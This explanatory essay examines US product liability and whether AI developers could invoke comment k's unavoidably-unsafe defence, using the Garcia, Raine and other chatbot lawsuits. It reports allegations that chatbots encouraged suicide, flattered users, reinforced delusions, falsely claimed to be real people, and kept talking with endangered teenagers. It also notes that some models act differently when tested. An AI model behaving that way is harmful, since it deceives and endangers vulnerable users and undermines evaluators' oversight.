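# Unavoidably unsafe products and the liability of general-purpose AI developers

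## How product liability works and why the question arises for AI

Under American product liability law, a person injured by a product can make its manufacturer or seller pay for the harm, usually without showing that the company was careless. An old exception protects the makers of useful products that nobody knows how to make safe. The standard example is a rabies vaccine that quite often did patients serious harm but saved them from a certain and dreadful death. Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may want to claim the same protection. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the family sues, and the developer answers that no one yet knows how to make such a system fully safe. Courts may soon have to decide whether the exception covers that defense. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports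 that in one week of October 2026, state attorneys general filed eight complaints against the company and private plaintiffs filed another five, though not all of them concerned injuries.

### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrongful act, or failure to act, for which the victim can sue. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. The patient, now the plaintiff, sues the surgeon, the defendant, for money called damages. Damages cover the plaintiff's losses, sometimes including pain and suffering, and a court can add punitive damages if the defendant behaved especially badly.

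Many tort suits allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. Negligence is easier to prove against a driver who killed someone while looking at a phone than against a chatbot developer, because the developer's accuser has to identify what a careful company would have done differently. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect courts to look at expert opinion, common industry safety practices and any safety statute the company broke. They also point out that AI developers already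 owe a duty of care, since everyone owes one to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.

Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury. Someone cut by a kitchen knife cannot recover just because the knife was sharp, since knives are supposed to be sharp. Much of the difficulty in product cases is deciding what counts as defective, and the vaccine exception concerns that question.

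### From an exploding bottle to section 402A

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case to a refrigerator when one burst in her hand and cut it deeply. She could not name anything the bottling company had done wrong. An engineer from the glass manufacturer testified that the industry's tests for flawed bottles were "pretty near" infallible. That testimony hurt the bottler, because if reasonable tests would catch a flawed bottle, a flawed bottle in a restaurant suggests that somebody was careless. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the Supreme Court of California therefore held that the jury could infer negligence from the accident itself and upheld the verdict for Escola.

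Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result and disliked the route. Traynor thought it "needlessly circuitous" to stretch the idea of negligence until it covered companies that might have done nothing careless, and proposed holding manufacturers liable for defective products openly. The opinion gave three reasons, which still dominate the subject:

- An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers.
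- The manufacturer can foresee some hazards and guard against them, as the public cannot, and making it pay discourages the sale of dangerous goods.
- Injured people know little about how a factory works, so they can seldom answer a company's evidence that it took every precaution.

Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the whole Supreme Court of California sided with Traynor. William Greenman had been given a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, and was using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. He took more than ten months to notify the manufacturer, which argued that the delay barred his claim under the state's sales statute. The court held that rules written for commerce between buyers and sellers should not decide an injured person's claim against a manufacturer he had not dealt with. It said a manufacturer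 is strictly liable when it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the article injures someone. The court upheld the jury's award of $65,000 to Greenman.

In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, put much the same rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Anyone in the business of selling a product is liable for physical harm it causes if it reaches the user "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the seller took "all possible care". According to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the vast majority of states have adopted the section. Courts then extended the rule to bystanders. A Kentucky opinion, reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong in *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User* (2016),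 covered bystanders whose injury the seller could reasonably foresee, partly because a manufacturer can insure against harm to them as easily as against harm to buyers. This could matter for AI, where the person harmed may never have used the model.

When a danger really is unavoidable, Traynor's deterrence argument loses much of its force, at least in the short run, because no amount of care would remove the danger. A company that had to pay for every injury might also withdraw a product that people need. But his argument for spreading the loss is as strong as before, because the vaccine's maker can still insure and the patient is still injured. An exception for unavoidable dangers gives up some compensation to keep useful products on sale. Whether that is worthwhile for AI depends heavily on how much of the danger is unavoidable.

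### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, sorts defects into three categories, which section 402A had not done. Most courts now use these categories.

In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from the intended design. Whether Escola's bottle had weak glass or too much gas, it was not the bottle the company meant to sell, and thousands like it did not explode. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, which every unit shares. Greenman's experts testified that the set screws holding the Shopsmith together were inadequate, that ordinary vibration worked the parts loose, and that better fastenings existed. A perfectly built Shopsmith would have had the same weakness. A failure to warn is a defect in what the seller tells the user. An acidic drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas when it mixes with bleach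 may be well designed and well made but still defective if its label does not mention bleach.

Whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing or a design defect can decide a case. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup whose rear axle had come apart, and a Texas jury awarded $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. CALI records that the state's supreme court ordered a new trial in 2007 because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that question, the jurors might have been faulting the design, and in Texas a plaintiff who challenges a design has to prove that a safer alternative existed.

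Most complaints about chatbots will probably concern design and warnings, since everyone who uses a given version of a model uses a copy of the same trained system. A plaintiff could instead claim a manufacturing defect. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and a reply that violates one looks a little like a departure from what the Texas court called the product's "planned output". But the copy that produced the reply is identical to the copies that behaved well for other people, so the complaint is still about the design.

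### State law and the Restatements

Product liability law in the United States varies by state because tort law belongs mostly to the states. Judges made most of it case by case, and legislatures have sometimes changed it. The same chatbot could therefore be legally defective in one state and not in another. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary considerably from state to state. North Carolina's legislature banned strict product liability in 1995. Alabama's supreme court, in a 1976 opinion available on Justia, let plaintiffs sue in the words of section 402A but kept the idea of fault. Many courts that did adopt the section dropped the word "unreasonably" from it.

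The Restatements exist partly to bring some order to this variety. Each one summarises an area of law in numbered rules, known as the black letter, followed by comments that explain them. They look like statutes, but courts may follow or ignore them. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) counts nearly 10,000 judicial opinions that cite them and finds that judges often parse the comments as closely as the rules. Balganesh considers this a mistake, because a Restatement is a digest of earlier opinions and no legislature voted on its wording. The criticism is relevant here because the exception for unavoidable dangers appears in comment k, a single explanatory paragraph, and not in the black letter of section 402A. Comment k has legal force only where a state's courts or legislature have given it some.

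The 1998 Restatement has separate rules for prescription drugs and medical devices, and the American Law Institute describes it as superseding section 402A. But the Institute cannot repeal a state's case law, so a state whose courts adopted section 402A keeps it until those courts or the legislature decide otherwise. An AI company sued in all fifty states would therefore face the old rule in some, the new rule in others, and a mixture of the two in the rest.

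### How a general-purpose model is made

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The function contains a vast set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model passages from a collection that includes much of the text on the internet, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. The developer then trains the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and rewards outputs that score well (reinforcement learning). This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks over many steps. The developer then either runs the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an app,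 or publishes the trained numbers for anyone to run. If it runs the model itself, it can also add written instructions, filters and monitoring.

No engineer writes the reply that a particular user will see, and an engineer who dislikes a reply cannot find the line of code responsible and delete it. Engineers can retrain the model, add a filter or change the instructions, then test the result on a sample of conversations that is always tiny compared with the range of things people might type. AI developers have no equivalent of the bottle makers' "pretty near" infallible pressure test. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release published by AAP for a large international review of AI safety, describes current techniques for managing risk as fallible and adds that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour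 accordingly.

Developers may argue, as a May 2026 article in the National Law Review anticipates, that ordinary design-defect analysis does not fit general-purpose AI systems because no specific piece of programming accounts for a specific output. The argument is weak as a complete answer, because developers choose the training data, the behaviour they reward, the filters, the warnings and the age limits, which are all ordinary design decisions. It is stronger on causation, since a plaintiff may struggle to prove that a different choice in training would have prevented a particular reply.

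Evidence about safeguards can help either side in a lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring to limit the damage if one fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A defendant can cite this evidence to show that some danger remains whatever a company does, but a plaintiff can also use it to show that a company can do a good deal to reduce the danger, and ask why this one did less.

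Judges will probably face these arguments before any regulator settles them. Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of such models "anemic" and notes that tort law applies to a new technology automatically, even before legislatures pass statutes about it.

### The steps a court would take

Under comment k, a useful product that nobody can make safe for its ordinary use with current knowledge is not defective if its maker prepared it properly and gave proper warnings. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site reproduces the full text under the title *Comment k*. A court considering a comment k defence from an AI developer would have to work through several questions, roughly in this order.

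1. Is a chatbot, or the model behind it, a product at all? If it is a service or a form of speech, strict product liability may never apply, and the developer has no need of the defence.
2. Is the design defective under the test that the state uses? The plaintiff has to get this far before the developer has anything to excuse.
3. Does the state follow comment k, and what does its version require?
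4. Does the defence cover anything besides drugs, vaccines and similar medical products?
5. Could the developer have avoided the danger that caused this injury? The answer may differ between, say, encouragement of suicide and an invented fact in a legal brief.
6. What does the developer still owe if the defence succeeds? Comment k lifts strict liability, and a claim that the company was careless can survive it.

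Judges make most product liability law, so they can also consider how a ruling would affect companies' spending on safety. A legislature that disagrees with the ruling can override it with a statute.

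## The first chatbot lawsuits and whether a chatbot is a product

Comment k is an exception to strict liability under section 402A, which applies only to sellers of products. A patient injured in surgery has bought a service and must prove that the surgeon was careless. A reader misled by a book has bought ideas and usually has even less chance of recovering damages. So when a family claims that a badly designed chatbot led to a child's death, the company's quickest defense is that it never sold a product. If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims fail.

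OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families suing it reply that its design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. OpenAI's argument is in tension with a comment k defence, which presupposes a product. Defendants can plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, so OpenAI could try both, but it has good reason to contest whether ChatGPT is a product first.

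### The mushroom book

The older rule about ideas comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a federal appeals court decision applying California law. Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill after eating what they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost. The court reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not.

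Judge Sneed noted that the Restatement's examples of products are all physical things, such as tires, cars and insecticides. He also thought strict liability would make people afraid to share what they know. He accepted that it may discourage innovation in ordinary goods too, but considered that a much smaller loss than losing new ideas. The plaintiffs proposed limiting the rule to how-to books about dangerous activities, but Sneed rejected this because he doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live.

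The plaintiffs' better argument was that several courts had held an aeronautical chart with wrong information about terrain or a landing approach to be a defective product, even though a chart only conveys information. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be such a tool.

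Suppose a mushroom picker today photographs a find and asks a chatbot whether it is edible. The picker is using the chatbot as an instrument, much as a pilot uses a chart, so a wrong answer resembles a faulty compass. But the answer is prose, and the same person may then ask the chatbot how to live a good life, which is the kind of question Sneed wanted to keep away from strict liability. A general-purpose model therefore resembles both a compass and a book. The comparison with Putnam is also imperfect, because Putnam published what two British authors had written, while an AI developer trains the system that composes the reply. Sneed's fear that authors would stop writing has less force when the author is a machine, but his concern for the people who want the information applies as much as before.

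### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A boy's mother filed the first wrongful death suit against an AI company in October 2024. The case ended before trial, so this account of the boy and the app relies on her complaint. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and nobody ever tested hers.

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and built their own. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He talked mostly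 to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of whom professed love for him and kissed him in the story they were writing together. He quit his basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his bedroom. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told one of the characters that he could come home to her right now. The character asked him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

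His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied most of the defendants' motions to dismiss. She began by noting that Florida has adopted section 402A, which lists examples of products but does not define the word. To decide whether strict liability extends to something new, the Florida Supreme Court has looked at the purpose of the rule and at what other states do. It had already extended the rule in this way to injured bystanders and to companies that lease goods without selling them. The leasing precedent could matter for AI, since a chatbot subscriber pays by the month and never owns the chatbot.

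Conway then reviewed the conflicting decisions on software. A California judge had found Facebook more like a service, without deciding whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. A federal judge in the same state had let product claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms. A Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by a person who was hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked and did not depend on any ideas it conveyed.

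Conway applied that distinction to Garcia's complaints about Character A.I. Some concerned content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Garcia also complained that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent material, and programmed the characters to stammer, show the dots that appear when a person is typing, and often insist that they were real. Conway held that the app is a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas expressed in it.

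The distinction will be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, and nobody needs to read any messages to see it. The stammer is less clear, because it consists of words in the chatbot's reply. Conway tied the harmful conversations to design by observing that they were only possible because of the alleged design defects. But everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so that reasoning, taken literally, would let a plaintiff call any reply a design defect. On a social network, users write the posts and the company designs the feed, so a court can often separate content from design by asking who made what. That question doesn't help with a chatbot, because the company made both the replies and the design.

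The San Francisco Focal reports a case in which a chatbot's ideas are hard to separate from its design. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that, after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a sort of philosophy tutor, brought up dark existential themes unprompted, and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. A judge following Sneed would treat conversation about Stoic philosophy as ideas. But the family also says that the system neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy asked whether he should kill himself, and that it complied when he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death. Those allegations concern how the system responds to a user in danger, and they look much more like the missing age check, although the family says the philosophy is what drew him in.

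### Google as the maker of a part

Conway also let Garcia's claims against Google proceed, on a theory that could apply to many general-purpose AI developers. A company that supplies a component can be liable for the finished product if the component was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character A.I. was first built at Google, and that Google supplied computing power that the product could not have existed without. Google denied that any of its proprietary components went into the app.

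If the theory holds, a developer that licenses its model to a companion app could face strict liability for the death of an app user it never dealt with. But under Conway's ruling, Google would not have become a supplier of parts merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. A developer that publishes a paper describing its methods is therefore in a better position than one that helps a customer fit its model into a product. Conway did not consider a developer that publishes a trained model for anyone to download, which falls somewhere between the two.

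### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because the characters' messages are speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as an earlier case had allowed a beer vendor to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech.

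She reasoned that the defendants had compared Character A.I. with video games and social media, both of which courts have protected, without explaining how it was relevantly similar to them. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas through plot and dialogue. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform that hands moderation to an AI tool has still made an expressive choice. A similar question arises for Character A.I., because nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read.

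FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory, and the analysis does leave out a good deal. Sneed protected books partly because of what readers would otherwise lose, and a reader can learn from a paragraph whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a disputed election wants ideas, and if developers were liable for every harmful explanation, they would probably make their chatbots refuse to discuss elections. But Garcia's complaint about age checks would survive even if every message counted as speech. The ruling was also provisional, and another judge could reach the opposite result without contradicting much of it.

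### What the Garcia ruling left open

Conway dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and a few others survived. The negligence ruling matters if a later court decides that chatbots are services, because a plaintiff can use it without proving that a chatbot is a product. Florida law normally holds no one liable for another person's suicide without a special duty, such as a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody, and Conway found no such custody here. But she held that a company that releases something that foreseeably endangers people, and can control the risk, owes them a duty to reduce it or take precautions.

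The judge did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a different design would have kept Sewell alive. Those questions were for a jury, but in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No appeals court reviewed the order, because a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss, as FIRE notes. The order therefore does not bind other judges. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the case, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, goes further than the ruling, which covered one app and only part of the complaint, at the earliest stage of one case.

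The ruling's practical effect was larger. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that it would lead lawyers to file more such cases, and they did. He also wondered whether these early wins were giving plaintiffs false hope, which depends mostly on what happens in San Francisco.

### Raine and the San Francisco cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their allegations that ChatGPT advised their son on methods of suicide and offered to help him draft a note. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims fail but the negligence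 claims remain.

More suits followed, and on 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination is a California procedure that puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who can decide common legal questions once while each suit keeps its own plaintiff and facts. Seven plaintiffs had asked for coordination and OpenAI supported them, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a murder-suicide, opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge was appointed, and the stay expressly covered challenges to the pleadings. This delayed the stage at which OpenAI would normally ask a judge to rule that ChatGPT is not a product.

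The memorandum behind that petition lists the features the plaintiffs object to. They say that ChatGPT has:

- a persistent memory that stores intimate details about the user;
- human mannerisms meant to convey empathy;
- a heightened tendency to flatter users and affirm their feelings (engineers call this sycophancy);
- a habit of drawing conversations out over many turns;
- round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships.

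These are the plaintiffs' descriptions, and no judge has found that they are accurate or that the features are harmful. The plaintiffs chose the list well for arguing that a chatbot is a product, because almost everything on it concerns how the system behaves over weeks of use, and only the flattery depends much on what a given message says. The list also helps them against a comment k defense, since a developer will find it harder to argue that a memory feature is unavoidable than that an occasional bad reply is.

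The plaintiffs' lawyers have also specified which product they mean. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from one of the organisations representing the families, names GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT during most of the events in the early cases. In *Garcia*, the product was the app and the model was a component of it. When one company makes both, the difference hardly affects who pays. But it could matter under comment k, because the app's owner may be able to use an age limit or a filter to control a danger that nobody can train out of the model.

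The proceeding has grown a lot since February. The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December 2026, and they are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. There seems to be no ruling on the pleadings yet, so whether ChatGPT is a product remains undecided in the court where the answer will affect the most people.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists its main defences as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

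The causation argument is a serious one. OpenAI says the full chat history shows ChatGPT urging Adam more than 100 times to contact a crisis line or someone he trusted, and that the excerpts in the complaint leave this out. It filed the complete transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either side's account. According to the plaintiffs' own memorandum, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Some of them would have died by suicide even if they had never used it, so a death that follows long conversations with a chatbot does not by itself show that the conversations caused it. A family has to show how the chatbot affected the particular person who died.

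The hundred referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked as designed, but they are also evidence that the system repeatedly detected a boy in danger and the conversations continued anyway. A jury might be more troubled by the continued conversations than reassured by the referrals, particularly if the plaintiffs can show that ending the conversation or notifying a parent was feasible. Courts weigh feasible alternatives under the tests for defective design.

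Misuse is a weaker defence, at least on the facts reported so far. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports the company's position that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions. OpenAI points to terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit queries about self-harm. But few teenagers read such terms, so they are a poor guide to how teenagers will behave, and a company whose chatbot refers people to crisis lines evidently expected some users to be in crisis. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also argued that GPT-4o passed thorough mental-health testing before release. If true, this bears on negligence but matters much less to strict liability, although testing could help to show that a product was properly prepared, as comment k requires.

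Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, has protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Under the statute, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else. To use this defense, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's replies came from someone else, presumably the user who typed the prompt or the many people whose writing went into the training data. That is difficult to argue about newly composed sentences, because the statute doesn't protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. Lawyers still regard the statute's application to AI as unsettled, and Conway did not discuss it in the *Garcia* order.

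A developer that is sued will naturally try Section 230 because, where it applies, it can stop a claim before trial without anyone examining the design. A comment k defense invites a long examination of the design, with experts on both sides.

### The federal cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025. His family say that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions. The deaths led to two suits, the First County Bank case in San Francisco and a federal case on behalf of Soelberg's estate. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause its case in favour of the San Francisco one. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he thought the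 cases did not overlap enough to justify standing aside, because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim. Seeborg decided only where the case would be heard, but his ruling means that a federal judge could decide whether ChatGPT is a product before Schulman does, and the two could disagree.

Like Soelberg's mother, the victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University were killed by someone else who had been using the chatbot. Two nearly identical complaints, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), reached the federal court in Tallahassee. Both open with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder". No court has endorsed that opinion. Florida's rule on bystanders favours plaintiffs in this position. Causation is harder for them to prove, because the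 defendants will say that the gunman's choice broke the causal chain between the chatbot and the injury.

### The states' suits

The state attorneys general have largely avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection statute and the common law, and asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same lawyers had helped to prepare.

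The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and the reinforcement of delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. To win on the main allegation, a state must prove that the company deceived people, regardless of whether the deception concerned a product, a service or an idea. In *Garcia*, Conway had already let a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices statute go forward because the characters insisted they were real people.

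Comment k would be no defence to a claim of that kind, because a company can mislead people about a product's dangers even when those dangers are unavoidable. The suits may also make the defence harder to use in other cases. A developer that relies on comment k has to show that it warned users properly, and a state attorney general will already have collected the advertisements in which the developer reassured them.

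### No ruling on comment k so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether comment k covers a generative AI model, and journalists have not reported any defendant pleading it. In *Garcia*, Conway relied on section 402A without mentioning the comment. The defendants argued about speech, products and duty, and did not claim that the app's dangers were unavoidable. The reported defences in OpenAI's answer to the Raines do not include comment k.

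The lack of reports that defendants have invoked comment k is weaker evidence than the absence of rulings on it. In California, a defendant's answer commonly lists every defence the lawyers can think of, some in a single sentence, and reporters cover only the newsworthy ones. One of the thirty or so San Francisco case files could easily contain a line invoking comment k that no one has written about.

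Timing explains much of this. A defendant usually needs comment k late in a case, after a design defect claim has survived and experts have testified about what a safer design would have looked like. *Garcia* settled long before that, and the San Francisco plaintiffs are still waiting for a ruling on whether their product claims can stand. Defendants may also be reluctant to plead comment k because it means telling the jury that their product is dangerous and that nobody knows how to fix it. That would be uncomfortable for OpenAI, which is defending GPT-4o as thoroughly tested while nine states accuse the company of overstating the model's safety.

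## How courts decide that a design is defective

If Judge Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a product, the families suing OpenAI will still have to persuade jurors that its design was defective. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer version. States differ over which test to use and who has to prove what, so courts in different states could reach different verdicts on the same chatbot and the same evidence.

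### What an ordinary consumer expects

The consumer-expectations test comes from comment i to section 402A, under which a product is unreasonably dangerous if the danger goes "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer". According to the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the test's original purpose was to make clear that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective just because of their well-known health risks.

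The test works well when a product plainly fails. Jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight is less safe than drivers expect. The test works badly for obvious dangers, because a maker could escape liability for a needless hazard by leaving it in plain view. California's highest court rejected that result in 1972, holding that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though the hole was obvious.

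Complicated products cause a different problem because consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be, as the law professor John Wade pointed out in 1973. Most people who use a chatbot know that it makes mistakes, but few could say how often they should expect it to fail to notice that a user is in danger, or whether it should be as safe after three hundred messages as after three.

### Wade's seven factors

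Wade made the point in an article called *On the Nature of Strict Tort Liability for Products*, which became the standard starting point for the risk-utility test. It lists seven things for a court to consider:

1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public;
2. how likely it is to injure people, and how badly;
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need;
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive;
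5. whether users can avoid the danger by being careful;
6. whether users are likely to know about the danger, from common knowledge or from warnings;
7. whether the maker can spread the loss through its prices or through insurance.

A chatbot developer would do well on usefulness but worse on users' ability to protect themselves when the user is a suicidal fourteen-year-old or a delusional man. The ability to spread losses counts against almost any large company, however good its design. In practice, most cases depend on whether the maker could have removed the danger at a reasonable cost.

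A safer substitute for a product is different from a safer design of that product. Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article in a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, offers the therapy chatbot Therabot as a safer alternative to ChatGPT. Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot on 106 adults, and those with depression had 51% fewer symptoms on average. That is a reason to send a depressed person to Therabot, although the researchers concluded that it still needs a clinician's oversight. But Therabot doesn't write software or help with chemistry homework, so its existence does little to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer ChatGPT. A plaintiff would do better to point to a filter, an age check or a rule for ending conversations that OpenAI could have added.

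### California's two-part test

California uses both tests. Its rule comes from a case about a 1970 accident on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. Ray Barker, standing in for the regular operator, was using a high-lift loader to raise lumber on ground that sloped in several directions. When the load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts, and outriggers (extending arms that keep a machine steady). The manufacturer's experts replied that the loader was too bulky to roll over completely and that seat belts would have made it harder to get out in an emergency.

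Similar arguments will come up about chatbots. A rule that ends any conversation about suicide would stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide, but it might also cut off a person who has nobody else to talk to.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California gave plaintiffs two ways to prove that a design is defective. It overturned a verdict for the manufacturer because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. When weighing the two, jurors can consider how grave and how likely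 the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

The ruling was unusual in moving the burden of proof to the maker. The justices reasoned that the maker has the technical information about feasibility and cost, and that strict liability was supposed to spare injured people from having to prove such things. The maker therefore loses if jurors hear all the evidence and still cannot decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

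Lawyers for plaintiffs objected that any balancing of risks and benefits amounts to negligence under another name. The court answered that jurors use hindsight to judge the product, not the company's conduct. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if the design turns out to contain "excessive preventable danger". This makes the test stricter than negligence, but not by much, since a careful company would often have changed a design that fails the balance.

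Sixteen years later the court narrowed the consumer-expectations half of the rule. Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro. She said that a wheel had broken loose and crushed the floor into her feet. The jury awarded her $1.65 million after hearing that it could apply either test. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California held that it should have heard only about risks and benefits, because nobody's everyday experience tells them how a car's frame should behave in a collision at a particular speed and angle. (She kept the money, since the experts had argued about little except risks and benefits, and the mistake made no difference.)

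General Motors asked the court to abolish the consumer-expectations test, arguing that it was vague and unfair to makers of complex products. The court refused, but limited the test to cases in which ordinary users' experience is enough to show that a product fell below minimum safety. In those cases the maker may not respond with expert evidence about risks and benefits, so the choice of test can determine whether the jury hears the defendant's best evidence.

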